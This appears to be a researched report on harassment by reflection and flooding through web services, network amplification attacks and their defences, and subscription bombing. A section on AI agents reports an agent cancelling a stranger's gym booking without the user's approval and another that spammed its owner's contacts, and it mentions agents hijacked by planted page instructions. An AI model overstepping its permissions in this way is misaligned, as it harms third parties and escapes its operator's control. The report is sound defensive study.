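# AI agents and the use of ordinary web services for harassment: documented cases and proposed limits

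## How a harmless service can be turned against a third person

Many web services email, text, phone or send deliveries to people when somebody fills in a form. A shop confirms an order, a help desk acknowledges a complaint, a restaurant sends a reminder of a booking, or a courier delivers a parcel. Usually the service contacts the person who filled in the form, but someone with a grudge can enter another person's details so that they receive messages, calls or deliveries they never asked for. People have abused services in this way for more than twenty years. More recently, AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, have begun to use the same services, and not always for someone who means harm.

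### Four parties and an unchecked detail

Such a case involves up to four parties. The *sender* makes a request, the *intermediary service* is the legitimate service that acts on it, and the *target* is the third person whom the service then contacts or burdens. If the sender is an AI agent, there is also an *operator*, the person or organisation that set the agent running and holds its accounts. Someone who fills in a form himself is both sender and operator. When an agent makes the request, the operator, who could answer for it, may not know it is being made.

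Many agents also depend on a *model vendor*, the company that hosts the language model the agent calls. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the vendor sees those calls and the account they come from, but not what the agent then does. The target of the harassment sees the agent's actions but not the account.

The weakness common to these cases is that the service acts on an address, a phone number or a name that it has not checked. Jakobsson and Menczer (2003), in *Untraceable Email Cluster Bombs*, described it for web forms that trigger an email. The web of their day had no way to verify, without writing to the address, that it belonged to the person filling in the form. A malicious request therefore looks exactly like an ordinary one, and the people who run the service get no sign that anything is wrong. Nor can the target simply block the source,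 since the messages come from many honest machines. Jakobsson and Menczer doubted that a law against unwanted messages would deter much, because a site could hardly be liable for requests it had no means of telling apart from valid ones. (They also thought that if legislators did impose liability, even badly run sites might start to protect themselves.)

One obvious remedy is *confirmed opt-in*, also called double opt-in, in which a sign-up takes effect only after the owner of the address answers a confirmation message. This works well against unwanted subscriptions. It does much less against volume, as Jakobsson and Menczer saw, because the confirmation request is itself an unrequested email, and someone with a full inbox is little better off if the messages are confirmation requests rather than newsletters. Even a carefully designed service, if it has never dealt with a person, often cannot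 check their address except by sending a message to it.

Email is the most familiar instance, but Jakobsson and Menczer noted that the same reasoning applies to text messages and phone calls. They were extending earlier work by Byers, Rubin and Kormann on overwhelming a person with physical mail. A reservation system that lets one customer change another's booking has a closely related fault, because it does not check that the person giving an instruction is the one affected by it.

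### Reflection, amplification and flooding

Three terms describe what such a service can do to its target. The first is *reflection*, in which an intermediary service sends its response to someone who did not ask for it. For example, a woman booking a table online mistypes one letter of her email address, and the restaurant's confirmation goes to a stranger. Reflection can be accidental, as it is here, but it is hostile when the sender chooses the wrong address on purpose.

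Suppose the restaurant also sends a reminder on the day and a request for a review the morning after. The diner filled in one form, and the stranger has received three messages. This is *amplification*, reflection in which the target receives more than the sender had to send. It can be expressed as a ratio of what arrives to what was sent, here three messages to one request. The ratio is different when measured in bytes or in minutes of human effort, since a form takes seconds to complete and a mistaken delivery may take an afternoon to sort out.

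*Flooding* is harassment by volume, in which each message may be harmless but together they hide the messages that the recipient needs to see. Someone can easily delete three unwanted emails from a restaurant, but several hundred such notices in an afternoon are a problem even if every one is courteous and correctly formatted. Flooding does not require reflection, which means getting a service to send messages to the target, because a person can flood somebody from his own account. Nor does a single reflected message amount to flooding. But reflection suits flooding especially well because it spreads the messages across many senders. If 200 services each send three notices, the target receives 600 messages, while no service has sent more than three or has a record that looks like harassment.

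### Where flooding sits in research on online abuse

Research on online abuse has a category that fits flooding, though imperfectly. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a label that security conferences give to surveys), Thomas, Akhawe and colleagues (2021) reviewed more than 150 research papers and news articles on online hate and harassment. They sorted attacks into seven categories: toxic content, content leakage, overloading, false reporting, impersonation, surveillance, and lockout and control. The criteria included whether the attacker wants the target to see the attack, whether it needs text or images, and whether it needs privileged access to an account.

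Flooding belongs under *overloading*, a category in which the attacker either forces the target to work through hundreds of notifications or comments, or jams a channel so that the target cannot take part online at all. The listed examples include "notification bombing", mass negative reviews, raids on a comment section and denial-of-service attacks on a website. Thomas and colleagues class the damage as a loss of availability, the computer security term for being able to use a system when needed. They report frustration, fatigue and a reduced sense of emotional safety among the effects.

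Two of their criteria define the category: the target is meant to notice the attack, and the attack needs amplification to succeed. Neither requires abusive wording, which separates overloading from toxic content, where the harm lies in what a message says. A filter that looks for insults would therefore probably be of little use against a flood of booking confirmations. They use "amplification" more broadly than the sense given above, to cover any attack that needs coordinated action or a multiplying effect to succeed. This includes a crowd of people voting down someone's videos, even though no intermediary service is involved.

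Reflection also resembles false reporting, another of the seven, in which an attacker deceives an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, into acting against the target. A help desk or a restaurant has no authority over anyone, but it is similarly an honest party that does the attacker's work without knowing it. Flooding through ordinary services thus combines the effect of overloading with the deception of false reporting.

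The best-known figure from Thomas and colleagues does not measure how many people have been flooded with messages or notifications. In their survey of 50,000 people in 22 countries between 2016 and 2018, 48 per cent reported some form of online hate or harassment. The researchers wrote the questionnaire before they had settled their categories, and none of its questions asked about flooding.

The study's threat model is also limited to attackers who intend to harm the target emotionally or control the target by coercion. That restriction is sensible for a study of human harassment, but it matters for agents because it leaves out a flood that nobody intended, which the person receiving it may find just as hard to live with.

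### What an AI agent changes

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as browsing, filling in forms or sending mail. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists fetching information from a website and clicking a button on a user's behalf as examples of such actions. Chocron and colleagues describe an agent as a model combined with tools and a loop that feeds the result of each action back into the model before the next action. Jakobsson and Menczer used the word differently in 2003, for scripts that recognised a form by simple pattern matching and filled it in by fixed rules.

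Unlike a script, an agent works out the steps itself. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) defines agentic systems by their ability to pursue a goal without a behavioural script written in advance. An agent can use a site that nobody programmed it for because it reads the page, decides what the fields are for and carries on when the layout changes. It can also write a new message each time, which weakens defences that detect copies.

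An agent can also keep working while its operator does something else. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up an open-source agent called OpenClaw to compile a news digest and send it to him at 5.30 every morning, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). Such a program is useful for this task because it can run without anyone watching.

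None of these abilities is wholly new. Human spammers reword their messages, and the scripts of 2003 also ran unattended. Chocron and colleagues say that agents are no more anonymous by nature than people, since they act through the same accounts and networks and leave many of the same records. But agents make it easier to combine these abilities, which once took either a programmer for every site or a person at the keyboard. What the software does can also differ from what the operator asked for, by more than in any earlier form of this abuse.

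### Three situations that look alike from outside

Because of that gap, a case in which an agent burdens a stranger can mean any of three things about the people behind it.

The operator may intend the harm. Chocron and colleagues call such an operator malicious and name sustained harassment of a former partner as one possible use of an agent. The agent is then a tool, as the form-filling script was, and its operator has good reason to hide. The model's refusals offer some protection, but perhaps less than chatbot users would expect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites several studies in which models complied with harmful requests more often as agents than as chatbots.

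The operator may have a legitimate purpose but set the agent up carelessly, with an instruction that is far too broad (Chocron and colleagues give the example "resolve all complaints") or a routine that retries a failed action forever. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that agents from a platform called iLands filled inboxes around the world. Because the unwanted mail asked for money, it is unclear how far an operator could plead carelessness.

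An agent may also take a harmful course that nobody asked for. In August 2026 an Australian man wanted a place in a full fitness class and asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the gym's booking system had no safeguard to stop one customer from cancelling another's place. The agent used this gap to remove a stranger from the list. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises the public on cyber security, noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not undo it. The harm was small and there was no flood of any kind, but the case involved all four parties: the operator who made the request, the agent, the booking service, and a target who lost a place because the service acted on an instruction it had not checked.

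It is often hard to tell whether an agent misbehaved or its operator was careless. The Star reported that after Boyd gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts. Boyd said the agent had gone rogue, but one could equally say he was careless to connect a very new program to his address book. The reported facts fit both descriptions, and choosing between them requires details of the settings and instructions that outsiders seldom see.

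Common classifications do not settle how to categorize such harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates risks from malicious use from risks from malfunctions, but a retry routine that does just what its owner configured it to do does not clearly fit either category. Chocron and colleagues come closer by classifying any harm that a benign operator did not want as unintentional, then dividing it by source into operator failures, agent failures and outside interference. Interference includes cases in which a third party hijacks an agent by planting instructions in a page it reads, where the third party intends harm but the operator does not. They add that their distinction concerns only intent, so a benign operator may still bear responsibility for what the agent did.

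The target can rarely tell deliberate harassment from runaway software, since an inbox with 500 unwanted messages looks the same whoever is to blame. Researchers have a similar problem, because a count that mixes the two is a poor measure of how often people turn agents on one another. Few cases have been well described so far. Matias (2026), who studies online behaviour at Cornell University, wrote in mid-November that he expected both unintentional and directed harassment by agents to become more common, and asked whether anyone was collecting examples.

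### Three kinds of remedy

Defenders can stop much commercial spam and fraud by cutting off the profits. Thomas and colleagues observe that this does not work against harassment, because harassers are not motivated by money. The main proposals instead target the requests and the anonymity of whoever makes them.

- **Limiting volume:** a service caps how many requests it accepts or how many messages it sends in a given time (a *rate limit*), which it can do without knowing who is asking or why.
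- **Tracing the operator:** after an agent has done something harmful, an investigator links the observed action to the operator responsible for it (*attribution*), for which Chocron and colleagues propose a search of the model vendor's logs.
- **Identifying the agent in advance:** the agent presents information, ideally verifiable, about which agent is acting and who answers for it (*agent identity*), and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts the infrastructure for this among the things that further progress in agent safety will require.

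## Network amplification attacks and the effort to stop them

The best-measured case of reflection involves public servers rather than web forms or email. These servers answer short technical questions, such as what time it is or which numerical address matches a website's name, and attackers have used them to send huge amounts of data to computers that had not requested it. The result is a *denial-of-service attack*, in which so much traffic reaches a machine or its connection that ordinary users cannot get through. Engineers could count the servers involved, press for repairs and count again, so there is fairly good evidence about which defences worked.

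### Why a server answers a stranger

Data crosses the internet in packets, each carrying a destination address and a source address. The sending computer writes both, so it can forge the source address, which engineers call *spoofing*. A spoofed packet still arrives, but the reply goes to the forged address, just as a reply to a letter goes to whatever return address is on the envelope.

Forging a sender's address helps an attacker only under some protocols, the rules by which two computers communicate. Under TCP, which much web traffic uses, the server first sends a number to the address on the packet and waits for it to come back. A forger never sees the number and so cannot return it. UDP has no such handshake. The client sends a question and the server answers it, which saves time on short lookups. *Amplification Hell* (Rossow, 2014) describes how servers for many UDP services respond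 without checking the sender's address, so an attacker who puts the target's address on the requests can direct all the answers to the target. The target then receives traffic from perhaps thousands of legitimate servers and none from the attacker.

The handshake does the same job as confirmed opt-in on a web form, and it has a similar weakness, since a confirmation email is itself unrequested. *Exit from Hell?* (Kührer, Hupperich and colleagues, 2014) found that many servers repeat the handshake's first reply when they get no response. Of 23.5 million machines that answered on an old remote-login service, 12.2 per cent multiplied the traffic by 20 by doing this. When the researchers' computer sent a reply refusing the connection, only 7,247 machines still did so. A refusal therefore stops nearly all of the repetition, unless the target is too overloaded to send one.

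### Measuring the multiplication

Reflection hides the attacker, and amplification increases the amount of traffic that reaches the target. Rossow measured amplification with the *bandwidth amplification factor*, which is the number of payload bytes the server sends to the target divided by the number the attacker sends to the server. The payload is the content of a packet without the headers that carry its addresses. Rossow excluded headers so that the figures would stay valid if the lower layers of the network changed.

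He found usable features in 14 protocols, including those of file-sharing networks and online games, with amplification factors from 3.8 to 4,670. The highest was for the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which computers use to set their clocks. Many NTP servers had a diagnostic feature that let anyone request a list of their recent clients. An eight-byte request could send about 37 kilobytes to the target, so the attacker needed only about 0.02 per cent of the bandwidth that hit it.

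That figure, the highest in the range, is the average for the tenth of NTP servers with the longest answers. The average for all of them was 557. Because the request is so short, headers also matter, and counting the usual 28 bytes on every packet in both directions lowers the top factor to roughly 1,100. That was still enough for very large attacks. Kührer and colleagues cite one of 400 gigabits per second against a French hosting provider in February 2014, the largest observed up to that time.

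### Why limits on single servers fell short

Rossow calculated how much traffic an attacker could still direct at a target if every server answered any one address at most once a second. No single server could then do much damage. But he estimated that 1,451,000 NTP servers were open to abuse, with an average answer of about 4,455 bytes, so together they could still send a target 51.7 gigabits per second. The cap would work far better for smaller groups of servers, keeping the total from a group of 1,404 name servers below 100 megabits per second.

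Rossow recommended counting requests by the network they appear to come from, because a limit on each address leaves a large network exposed. He also warned that an attacker could exploit a badly designed limit by using up the target's allowance, which shuts the target out of the service. Designers of the limit for name servers addressed this by having the server send a shortened answer, so that a genuine client can ask again over TCP.

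The servers' operators also have trouble detecting the abuse. Rossow examined 12 days of traffic from a European internet provider with about a million users. Targets stood out because they received more than a thousand times as much data from certain servers as they had sent to them. The method found 15 attacks on the provider's customers, and the provider's security team knew of no others. Abused servers were much harder to identify. From the provider's side, the traffic between an attacked machine and the server flooding it looks fairly normal, and some innocent clients also receive far more than they send. Rossow's method wrongly flagged four servers that had only had trouble getting answers from other operators' machines.

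Better protocol design prevents most amplification attacks. A server can give each new client a token and answer only requests that include it, which proves that the client receives traffic at its stated address. It can also require a request to be about as long as the expected answer, so that the attacker gains nothing by reflecting it. But both methods add traffic or delay, and adding a handshake to an established protocol without cutting off older clients is very hard. For services already in use, turning off dangerous features was quicker.

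### The NTP clean-up

By late 2013 attackers had begun to exploit the time servers' client list, and Kührer and colleagues joined a campaign to get that feature disabled. They tracked the campaign's progress by scanning the internet's IPv4 addresses every week from November 2013 to February 2014. Each scan took 48 hours and covered the addresses in scrambled order to avoid burdening any one network. The researchers excluded about 3.7 million addresses at administrators' request. The number of servers that would provide the list peaked at 1,651,199 in mid-December.

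Security organisations and the equipment maker Cisco published instructions for disabling the feature. The researchers also sent lists of vulnerable addresses to people who could act on them, including the operations centres and security teams of hundreds of large internet providers. Clearing houses passed the warnings to their own subscribers. By 24 February 2014, ten weeks after the peak, the number of vulnerable servers had fallen by 92.4 per cent to 126,080. Another scan in June found 87,463.

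Millions of other time servers provide a rough comparison group for the campaign. They had a milder fault, which multiplied traffic about 24-fold, and the same change of settings fixed both faults. Nobody sent out lists of these servers, so their administrators had only the published advice and the news coverage to prompt them. The number of servers with either fault fell by about a third, from 7.36 million to 4.80 million. Excluding the servers on the lists, the number fell by roughly 18 per cent.

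Direct notification thus seems to have done much more than general advice, but this was not a controlled experiment. The servers on the lists were also the more dangerous ones, and attacks through them were in the news. Kührer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not prove which advisory or list caused the fall. They did check that the fall was not due to networks blocking their scanner. A second scanner elsewhere found only a few servers that the first had missed, and the counts for most other protocols had barely changed.

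The results varied widely by country. In the United States, 2.6 per cent of the servers counted in November were still vulnerable in February, against 35.1 per cent in France and 47.9 per cent in Taiwan. Kührer and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had more contacts at American providers than at Taiwanese ones. Some providers apparently acted for all their customers at once. In 73 networks, more than 100 vulnerable servers disappeared and none came back. The researchers took this as a sign of filtering by the provider, because so many separate administrators were unlikely to have acted within the same few days.

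It helped that time servers could still provide the time without the client list, and that newer versions of the software protected the feature with a handshake by default. Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024), in *The Age of DDoScovery*, contrast this with the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into addresses. Name servers have no single useless feature to remove, so their operators must limit, filter or shorten answers that somebody may need. While the number of vulnerable NTP servers was falling sharply, the number of open DNS servers stayed between 23 million and 25.5 million.

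More than a decade later, the NTP repair has largely held. NETSCOUT's *Unmasking the Swarm* (2026) puts the number of NTP servers that can still be abused in the low thousands. In the second half of 2025, the company, which sells protection against these attacks, still recorded more than 45,000 alerts involving NTP traffic, compared with over 8 million attacks of all kinds. It attributes the remaining vulnerable servers to late patching and abandoned machines.

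### Source address validation and who pays for it

Repairing servers does not stop attackers from forging source addresses. CAIDA, an internet measurement group at the University of California, San Diego, argued in a report to the US Department of Homeland Security that attackers keep looking for new services to exploit when engineers patch the old ones. The more general remedy is *source address validation*. An internet provider knows which addresses belong to its customers, so its equipment can drop any outgoing packet that carries a different source address. Paul Ferguson and Daniel Senie described this filter in BCP 38, which has been an official "best current practice" of the internet's engineers since May 2000.

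The check has to happen near the sender, because routers further along carry packets from many networks and usually cannot tell a forged address from a genuine one. In *Source Address Validation Deployment Status*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 96 per cent of the outgoing filtering they could locate took place within two steps of the source.

The target therefore cannot buy this protection for itself. The provider on the attacker's side must set up and maintain the filter and risk mistakenly dropping a customer's legitimate traffic, while people on other networks get the benefit. Its reputation may not suffer if it does nothing, because forged addresses also hide which network let the packets out. Similarly, the owner of an open time server loses only a little bandwidth while somebody else goes offline. This is the incentive problem of intermediaries, in which the harm falls on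 someone other than the party that could most easily prevent it. The same problem applies to a shop whose sign-up form sends mail to strangers.

Targets with money can instead pay a company to absorb the attack. Hiesgen and colleagues estimate that this market is worth more than 1.5 billion US dollars and suggest that its success has weakened the motive for collective action against the cause of the attacks. Network operators can commit to good routing practice through a voluntary scheme called MANRS. But Wang and colleagues report that only 1.6 per cent of networks take part, and even members may treat address filtering as optional.

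### How many networks filter

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the internet permits forged addresses. Since 2005, the Spoofer project (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) has collected results from volunteers who run a program that tries to send packets with forged addresses. By August 2013, they had tested fewer than 5 per cent of the internet's networks, or autonomous systems (sets of addresses that one organisation, such as an internet provider or a university, runs as a unit). According to Rossow, the project listed 24.6 per cent of the tested networks as fully permitting forgery and a further 13.9 per cent as partly permitting it.

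Kührer and colleagues found a way to test from outside whether a network blocks outgoing packets with false source addresses. They sent domain name lookups to machines across the internet, with each machine's address written into the query. Some faulty relays passed the lookups on without putting their own address on the packets, so the answers reached the researchers from servers they had never contacted. This meant that the relay's network had let out a packet with an address that did not belong to it. The test found up to 2,692 networks without outgoing filtering, or 301 on the most conservative estimate, which counted only answers from four well-known servers run by Google and OpenDNS. The test could not confirm that a network filters, because a network with no faulty relay gives the same result.

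That limitation still affects the newest figures. In January 2026 Wang and colleagues combined several methods and found consistent outgoing filtering in 11.0 per cent of the 2,648 IPv4 networks they could assess, and none in 85.8 per cent. For IPv6, the newer address system, the share with consistent filtering was 80.5 per cent. Operators are unlikely to be seven times as careful with one system as with the other. The IPv6 results come only from volunteers' tests, whereas the IPv4 results also draw on remote tests that mostly find missing filters. Brazil and India, where filtering appears to be rare, also supplied about half of the IPv4 address blocks in the sample. The 85.8 per cent is therefore probably too high for the internet as a whole, though it confirms that many networks do not filter. (The document is a draft by individual engineers that Wang and colleagues let lapse in September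 2026, and it has no standing as an internet standard.)

The same measurements offer a weak test of the incentive argument. Networks can also filter incoming packets with forged internal source addresses, which protects the network doing the filtering. If incentives determine whether networks filter, incoming filtering should be more common than outgoing filtering. It is more common by address block, at 24.4 per cent against 11.2 per cent, but less common among whole networks with consistent filtering, at 3.9 per cent against 11.0 per cent. The samples differ so much in size and method that neither comparison is conclusive.

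There is also little sign of steady improvement. *Martians Among Us* (2025) examined 84 sets of internet measurements and found a clear rise in the number of networks passing on packets whose source addresses should never appear on the public internet. These are the easiest false addresses to recognise, so a network that lets them through has neglected the simplest check, though it may still filter other forged addresses.

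### Fewer amplifiers, other weapons

Amplification has nonetheless become somewhat less important. Hiesgen and colleagues, several of whom work for NETSCOUT, note that the company counted 17 per cent fewer reflection attacks in 2022 than in 2021 and credited an industry campaign against forged addresses. Their independent data sources also showed declines of varying size. The timing fits the company's explanation but does not prove it. Hiesgen and colleagues also caution that companies publish reports on these attacks mainly to sell protection and sometimes choose figures that serve that purpose.

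Attackers have also found a stronger method than amplification, which is to send traffic directly from networks of hacked home routers and cameras. NETSCOUT says that such networks sent up to 30 terabits per second at their targets in 2025, 75 times the size of the record attack of February 2014. The malicious software on these devices generally lacks the privileges needed to forge their addresses, so a provider can trace the traffic to a particular customer's equipment. NETSCOUT's *Attacks on Demand* (2026) reports that direct methods made up 64.4 per cent of more than 9.1 million attacks in the first half of 2026, their third consecutive half-year of growth. DigiCert, which also sells protection, likewise says that attackers use amplification selectively.

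Cloudflare, which protects more than a fifth of the web, reported a shift towards reflection and amplification in the first half of 2026, with DNS-based attacks making up 34.3 per cent of network-level attacks (Cloudflare, 2026). That share does not measure amplification alone, because it includes DNS floods, which Cloudflare defines as coming directly from hacked devices. In the third quarter, Cloudflare (2026) reported DNS amplification separately, at 3.43 per cent of 18.2 million attacks, or about 620,000. This was more than triple the previous quarter's figure. Over the same period, amplification through a directory service called CLDAP fell by 99.5 per cent after a steep rise in the spring. Because these figures change so sharply between quarters, a single quarter is a poor guide to whether any defence has worked permanently.

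The NTP repair went faster than address filtering because administrators could switch off the client list at no cost, and their providers had often received a list of the affected machines. Filtering requires an operator to spend money to protect other people's networks, usually without evidence that its own is at fault. CAIDA tries to supply that evidence with a monthly report to operators' mailing lists that names networks from which it has received forged packets. Its *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026), which covers the United States and Canada, lists six networks as apparently repaired that month. The same month, nearly 26 years after BCP 38, the IESG, which approves internet standards, was taking final comments on a document setting out requirements for address validation within a single network (IESG, 2026).

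## Email floods through sign-up forms, 2003 to 2016

Web forms have the same weakness as the time servers, since anyone can put another person's address on a request. In some of the earliest research on the problem, *Defending Against an Internet-Based Attack on the Physical World* (first presented in 2002), Byers, Rubin and Kormann warned that a program could ask thousands of companies to post paper catalogues to one person. They had thought of the attack in September 2000 but kept it to themselves until they had countermeasures to offer and search engines had begun to accept queries from programs, which made the attack much more likely.

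Such a flood would be slow to detect, because the catalogues would arrive over days or weeks, and the postal worker on the route would probably be the first to notice. It would also be slow to end. Byers and colleagues found obscure instructions for getting off mailing lists, some of them impossible to follow. Less scrupulous firms took a removal request as proof that the address was in use. Firms also sold their lists, so more mail would come from companies that had never received a false sign-up request.

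Byers and colleagues found most possible defences weak. A site can make each visitor's computer solve a mathematical puzzle before it accepts a form. This deters attacks that need many requests per second, but a few hundred requests a day are enough to overwhelm a household with catalogues, and a computer can easily solve that many puzzles. They had more hope for tests that people pass and programs fail, such as copying out distorted text. Companies had little reason to add these tests, because they might drive customers away and a false request cost only a catalogue and the postage. A law could require the tests, but Byers and colleagues warned that such laws often do more damage than the attacks they are meant to prevent.

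They also suggested that the post office run decoy catalogue forms. A real customer rarely orders from dozens of companies in a short time, so the same name on many decoys would reveal an attack in progress that no single company could notice. Their lawyer thought that American computer crime law probably did not apply, because it usually requires unauthorised access and anyone could use these forms. Mail fraud law might apply, possibly with a separate count for every false request.

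### The same attack by email

In 2003, Jakobsson and Menczer extended the idea to email, text messages and phone calls. Each request looks normal to the site that receives it, so the sender is hard to trace.

The person behind the flood does only what ordinary visitors do, without breaking into anything, so the attack sets off no alarms. Some sites could not record which network address a form came from, and a logged address might lead only to a public computer or to an innocent person's infected one. Jakobsson and Menczer saw that making everyone identify themselves online could prevent such abuse, but would also stop people from using library computers anonymously. They hoped for a public debate about that trade-off.

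In April 2003 they tested the attack on their own temporary email accounts. Using about 4,000 forms, they filled an account's 2 megabytes of storage, a typical allowance for free email at the time, in less than an hour. The account then rejected all further mail. Immediate replies arrived in a burst, followed by a slower, steady flow of newsletters, spam and repeated confirmation requests. Confirmed opt-in can prevent much of the slow flow but not the burst, which includes the initial confirmation requests.

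### A site that waits for the user to write first

Jakobsson and Menczer proposed reversing the confirmation step so that the visitor emails the site. After filling in the form, the visitor sees a page with a link that opens a new message addressed to the site, and sends it from their own account. The site then checks that the message came through the mail server belonging to the address on the form, because a forger can put any sender's address on an email but cannot make it arrive from another provider's server. If no message comes, the site sends nothing, so a person whose address a stranger typed in gets no email.

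The scheme has three caveats:

- **Open relays:** some mail servers pass on mail for anyone, so a message that arrives through one proves nothing about the sender. The site must discard it.
- **Guessable messages:** the visitor's message must contain a random number that is hard to guess. Without it, a genuine message from one customer of an internet provider could appear to approve a false request in another customer's name.
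- **Shared servers:** the check cannot distinguish between people who use the same mail server, so a disgruntled employee could still flood an employer. Jakobsson and Menczer thought this would be self-defeating, because the employer could trace it.

The scheme also does not work for forms meant to contact someone else, such as a newspaper's form for sending an article to a friend. For these they recommended a CAPTCHA, a test for telling people from programs.

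They also proposed a filter for the recipient, because many sites would do nothing. The mail system would keep a list of everyone the user had ever written to or heard from, and during a flood it would remove mail from anybody else. This would give sites a reason to adopt the main remedy, because a site that has visitors write to it first would be on their lists. However, the filter would also remove a first message from a new client.

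The remedy of asking the user to email first does not seem to have caught on. It takes more effort than clicking a link, which matters to a shop that wants subscribers. The technical part is probably easier now, since the large mailbox providers require bulk senders to prove which domain their mail comes from. M3AAWG (2026), the current guidance from an industry group that works against messaging abuse, mentions that requirement. It also lists ten ways to protect a form, but asking the user to email first is not among them.

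### The attack of August 2016

On the weekend of 13 and 14 August 2016, after a few weeks of low-level activity, bots began submitting more than 1,000 sign-up requests a minute for over 100 government email addresses. Spamhaus' *Subscription Bombing* (2016) reports that this left the mailboxes useless for a considerable time. A few days later, a small flood targeted Spamhaus, which lists sources of junk email so that internet providers can block them.

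Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers computer crime, was another target. In Krebs on Security (2016), he writes that messages began arriving at about nine on the Saturday morning, one every two or three seconds. By the time he had cleared one page, another page or two had come in. He could hardly use his account for most of the weekend. After he had worked on the problem for almost a full day, one or two new newsletters were still arriving every minute. Krebs did not know who had done it or why. Spamhaus suspected a trial run for a service that would flood inboxes for a fee.

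Half of the attack consisted of account notices rather than mailing-list emails. The bots had opened accounts on websites that run on WordPress, a popular program for building sites, and the sites had emailed the new login details to the targets. Few people would think of such a notice as bulk mail. Spamhaus concluded that everyone whose web form triggers an email is responsible for preventing these attacks.

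### One message for each sign-up

Many businesses pay a specialist company to send their newsletters. Spamhaus reported that at one such company, nine addresses were "signed up over 9,000 times" in two weeks, which produced 81,000 confirmation emails. Laura Atkins, an email delivery consultant, described what seems to be the same case in Word to the Wise's *Subscription bombing, ESPs and Spamhaus*, with fewer than ten addresses each signed up to almost 10,000 lists. The 9,000 must therefore be the figure for each address rather than the total, which works out to about one email per sign-up.

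The amplification factor, counted in messages, was about one, because the attacker had to submit a form for each email the targets received. (For the time servers, the average factor was 557, measured in bytes.) The harm came from automation, which let the attacker submit thousands of forms, and from reflection, which delivered the resulting emails through reputable senders whose mail is hard to block. Each target received about 640 messages a day from this one company, an average of one every two and a quarter minutes, although each list had probably sent that person only one confirmation request.

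The ratio is much higher when measured in human effort. In *Subscription Bombing*, Payer and Wüest (2026) assume that someone who receives 1,000 unwanted emails deletes 800 of them in a second each and spends 30 seconds unsubscribing from each of the other 200. That takes 113 minutes, or about 38 dollars' worth of labour, and they estimate that sending the emails costs the attacker about one dollar.

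Confirmed opt-in can limit each sign-up to about one message, whereas an open list may keep sending newsletters indefinitely. This difference matters because Schneider, Shulman and colleagues (2020) found in a two-year study that a flood rented for one day often continued for months. Lists that use confirmed opt-in may still send more than one message, since Krebs found that some sent reminders when he ignored the first confirmation request.

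Accounts differ on how many of the lists in the attack used confirmed opt-in. Steve Linford, the head of Spamhaus, wrote that most did, in a statement reprinted in Word to the Wise's *Spamhaus comments on subscription attack* (2016). Krebs found that such lists sent a minority of the emails he saw. Both may be right, because Linford counted lists while Krebs looked at messages, and lists without confirmation keep sending after confirmed ones have stopped. Jeff Wilbur of the Online Trust Alliance reported after the attack that only 6 per cent of the top 200 online retailers used confirmed opt-in and 3 per cent used a CAPTCHA.

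### Blocking the senders

On Sunday 14 August, Spamhaus responded by adding tens of networks used by mail companies to its blocklist, including some that belonged to the largest companies in the business. According to Spamhaus, a full listing can keep a sender's mail out of up to 70 per cent of inboxes. In a listing notice, Spamhaus said that the listed company was failing to verify new subscribers. To be removed from the blocklist, the company had to clean up its address lists and prevent further abuse, using CAPTCHA and confirmed opt-in. The mail companies had not started the flood, and the listings did not affect the people responsible for it.

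Linford said that most of the listings were warnings with no effect on delivery, which Spamhaus used for companies it trusted to act quickly. But some must have affected delivery, because Krebs reported that clients of the listed companies were having trouble getting their marketing emails delivered. On 22 September Spamhaus introduced a separate type of listing that only warns.

Meanwhile the mail companies shared lists of the targeted addresses and of the network addresses submitting the forms, and Word to the Wise set up a chat channel for them. They also searched their customers' lists for addresses that had recently joined hundreds or thousands of lists. Atkins advised removing these addresses, or at least requiring customers' supposed subscribers to confirm that they had signed up before sending them anything more.

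A mail company can run such a search because it holds thousands of lists, while the owner of one list sees only a single unremarkable subscriber. The companies could therefore have found the abuse earlier. Word to the Wise's *Ongoing subscription form abuse* (2016) says that nobody, including the company that had sent the 81,000 confirmations, knew about it until the listings began. The usual monitoring tools count complaints, which suits ordinary spam because it does a little damage to many people, but a few people suffering badly hardly affect the total. Once they looked, some companies found single addresses that someone had added to thousands of their lists over a period of months.

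### CAPTCHA as the remedy

Spamhaus called a CAPTCHA the single best protection for a form and recommended combining it with confirmed opt-in. The CAPTCHA limits how fast a program can submit forms, and the confirmation keeps false sign-ups that get through from becoming lasting subscriptions. Since each form produced about one message, slowing submissions would shrink the flood in proportion. If each test took a person ten seconds, keeping up 1,000 sign-ups a minute by hand would require about 170 people.

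Byers and colleagues had recommended such tests more than a decade earlier, as had Jakobsson and Menczer. Sites had been slow to adopt them, partly because the tests put off real customers. Word to the Wise accepted CAPTCHA and confirmed opt-in only until the industry found something better. Ten years later M3AAWG still lists CAPTCHA first among its protections for forms, though it advises combining several. Payer and Wüest also recommend CAPTCHA but say that new AI tools are making it less effective. As of January 2026 they had seen no sign that attackers were using paid AI services to fill in the forms.

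### Whether to penalise the intermediaries

The best argument for the listings is that they worked when nothing else had. The mail companies had missed the abuse for months, but acted within days once their own deliveries were at risk. SendGrid's *Email Subscription DDOS Attacks* (2016) compares the episode to the campaign against open relays, which spammers had once used freely. Blocklists caused problems for the administrators of open relays until they fixed their servers. SendGrid is itself a mail company, so it was not arguing in its own favour. Jakobsson and Menczer were already describing open relays as rare in 2003, which also fits the comparison.

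The comparison is imperfect because an administrator could close a relay to strangers and still serve its intended users, while a sign-up form has to accept strangers. In this respect, the form is more like the name servers in the previous section, whose operators had no unnecessary feature to turn off.

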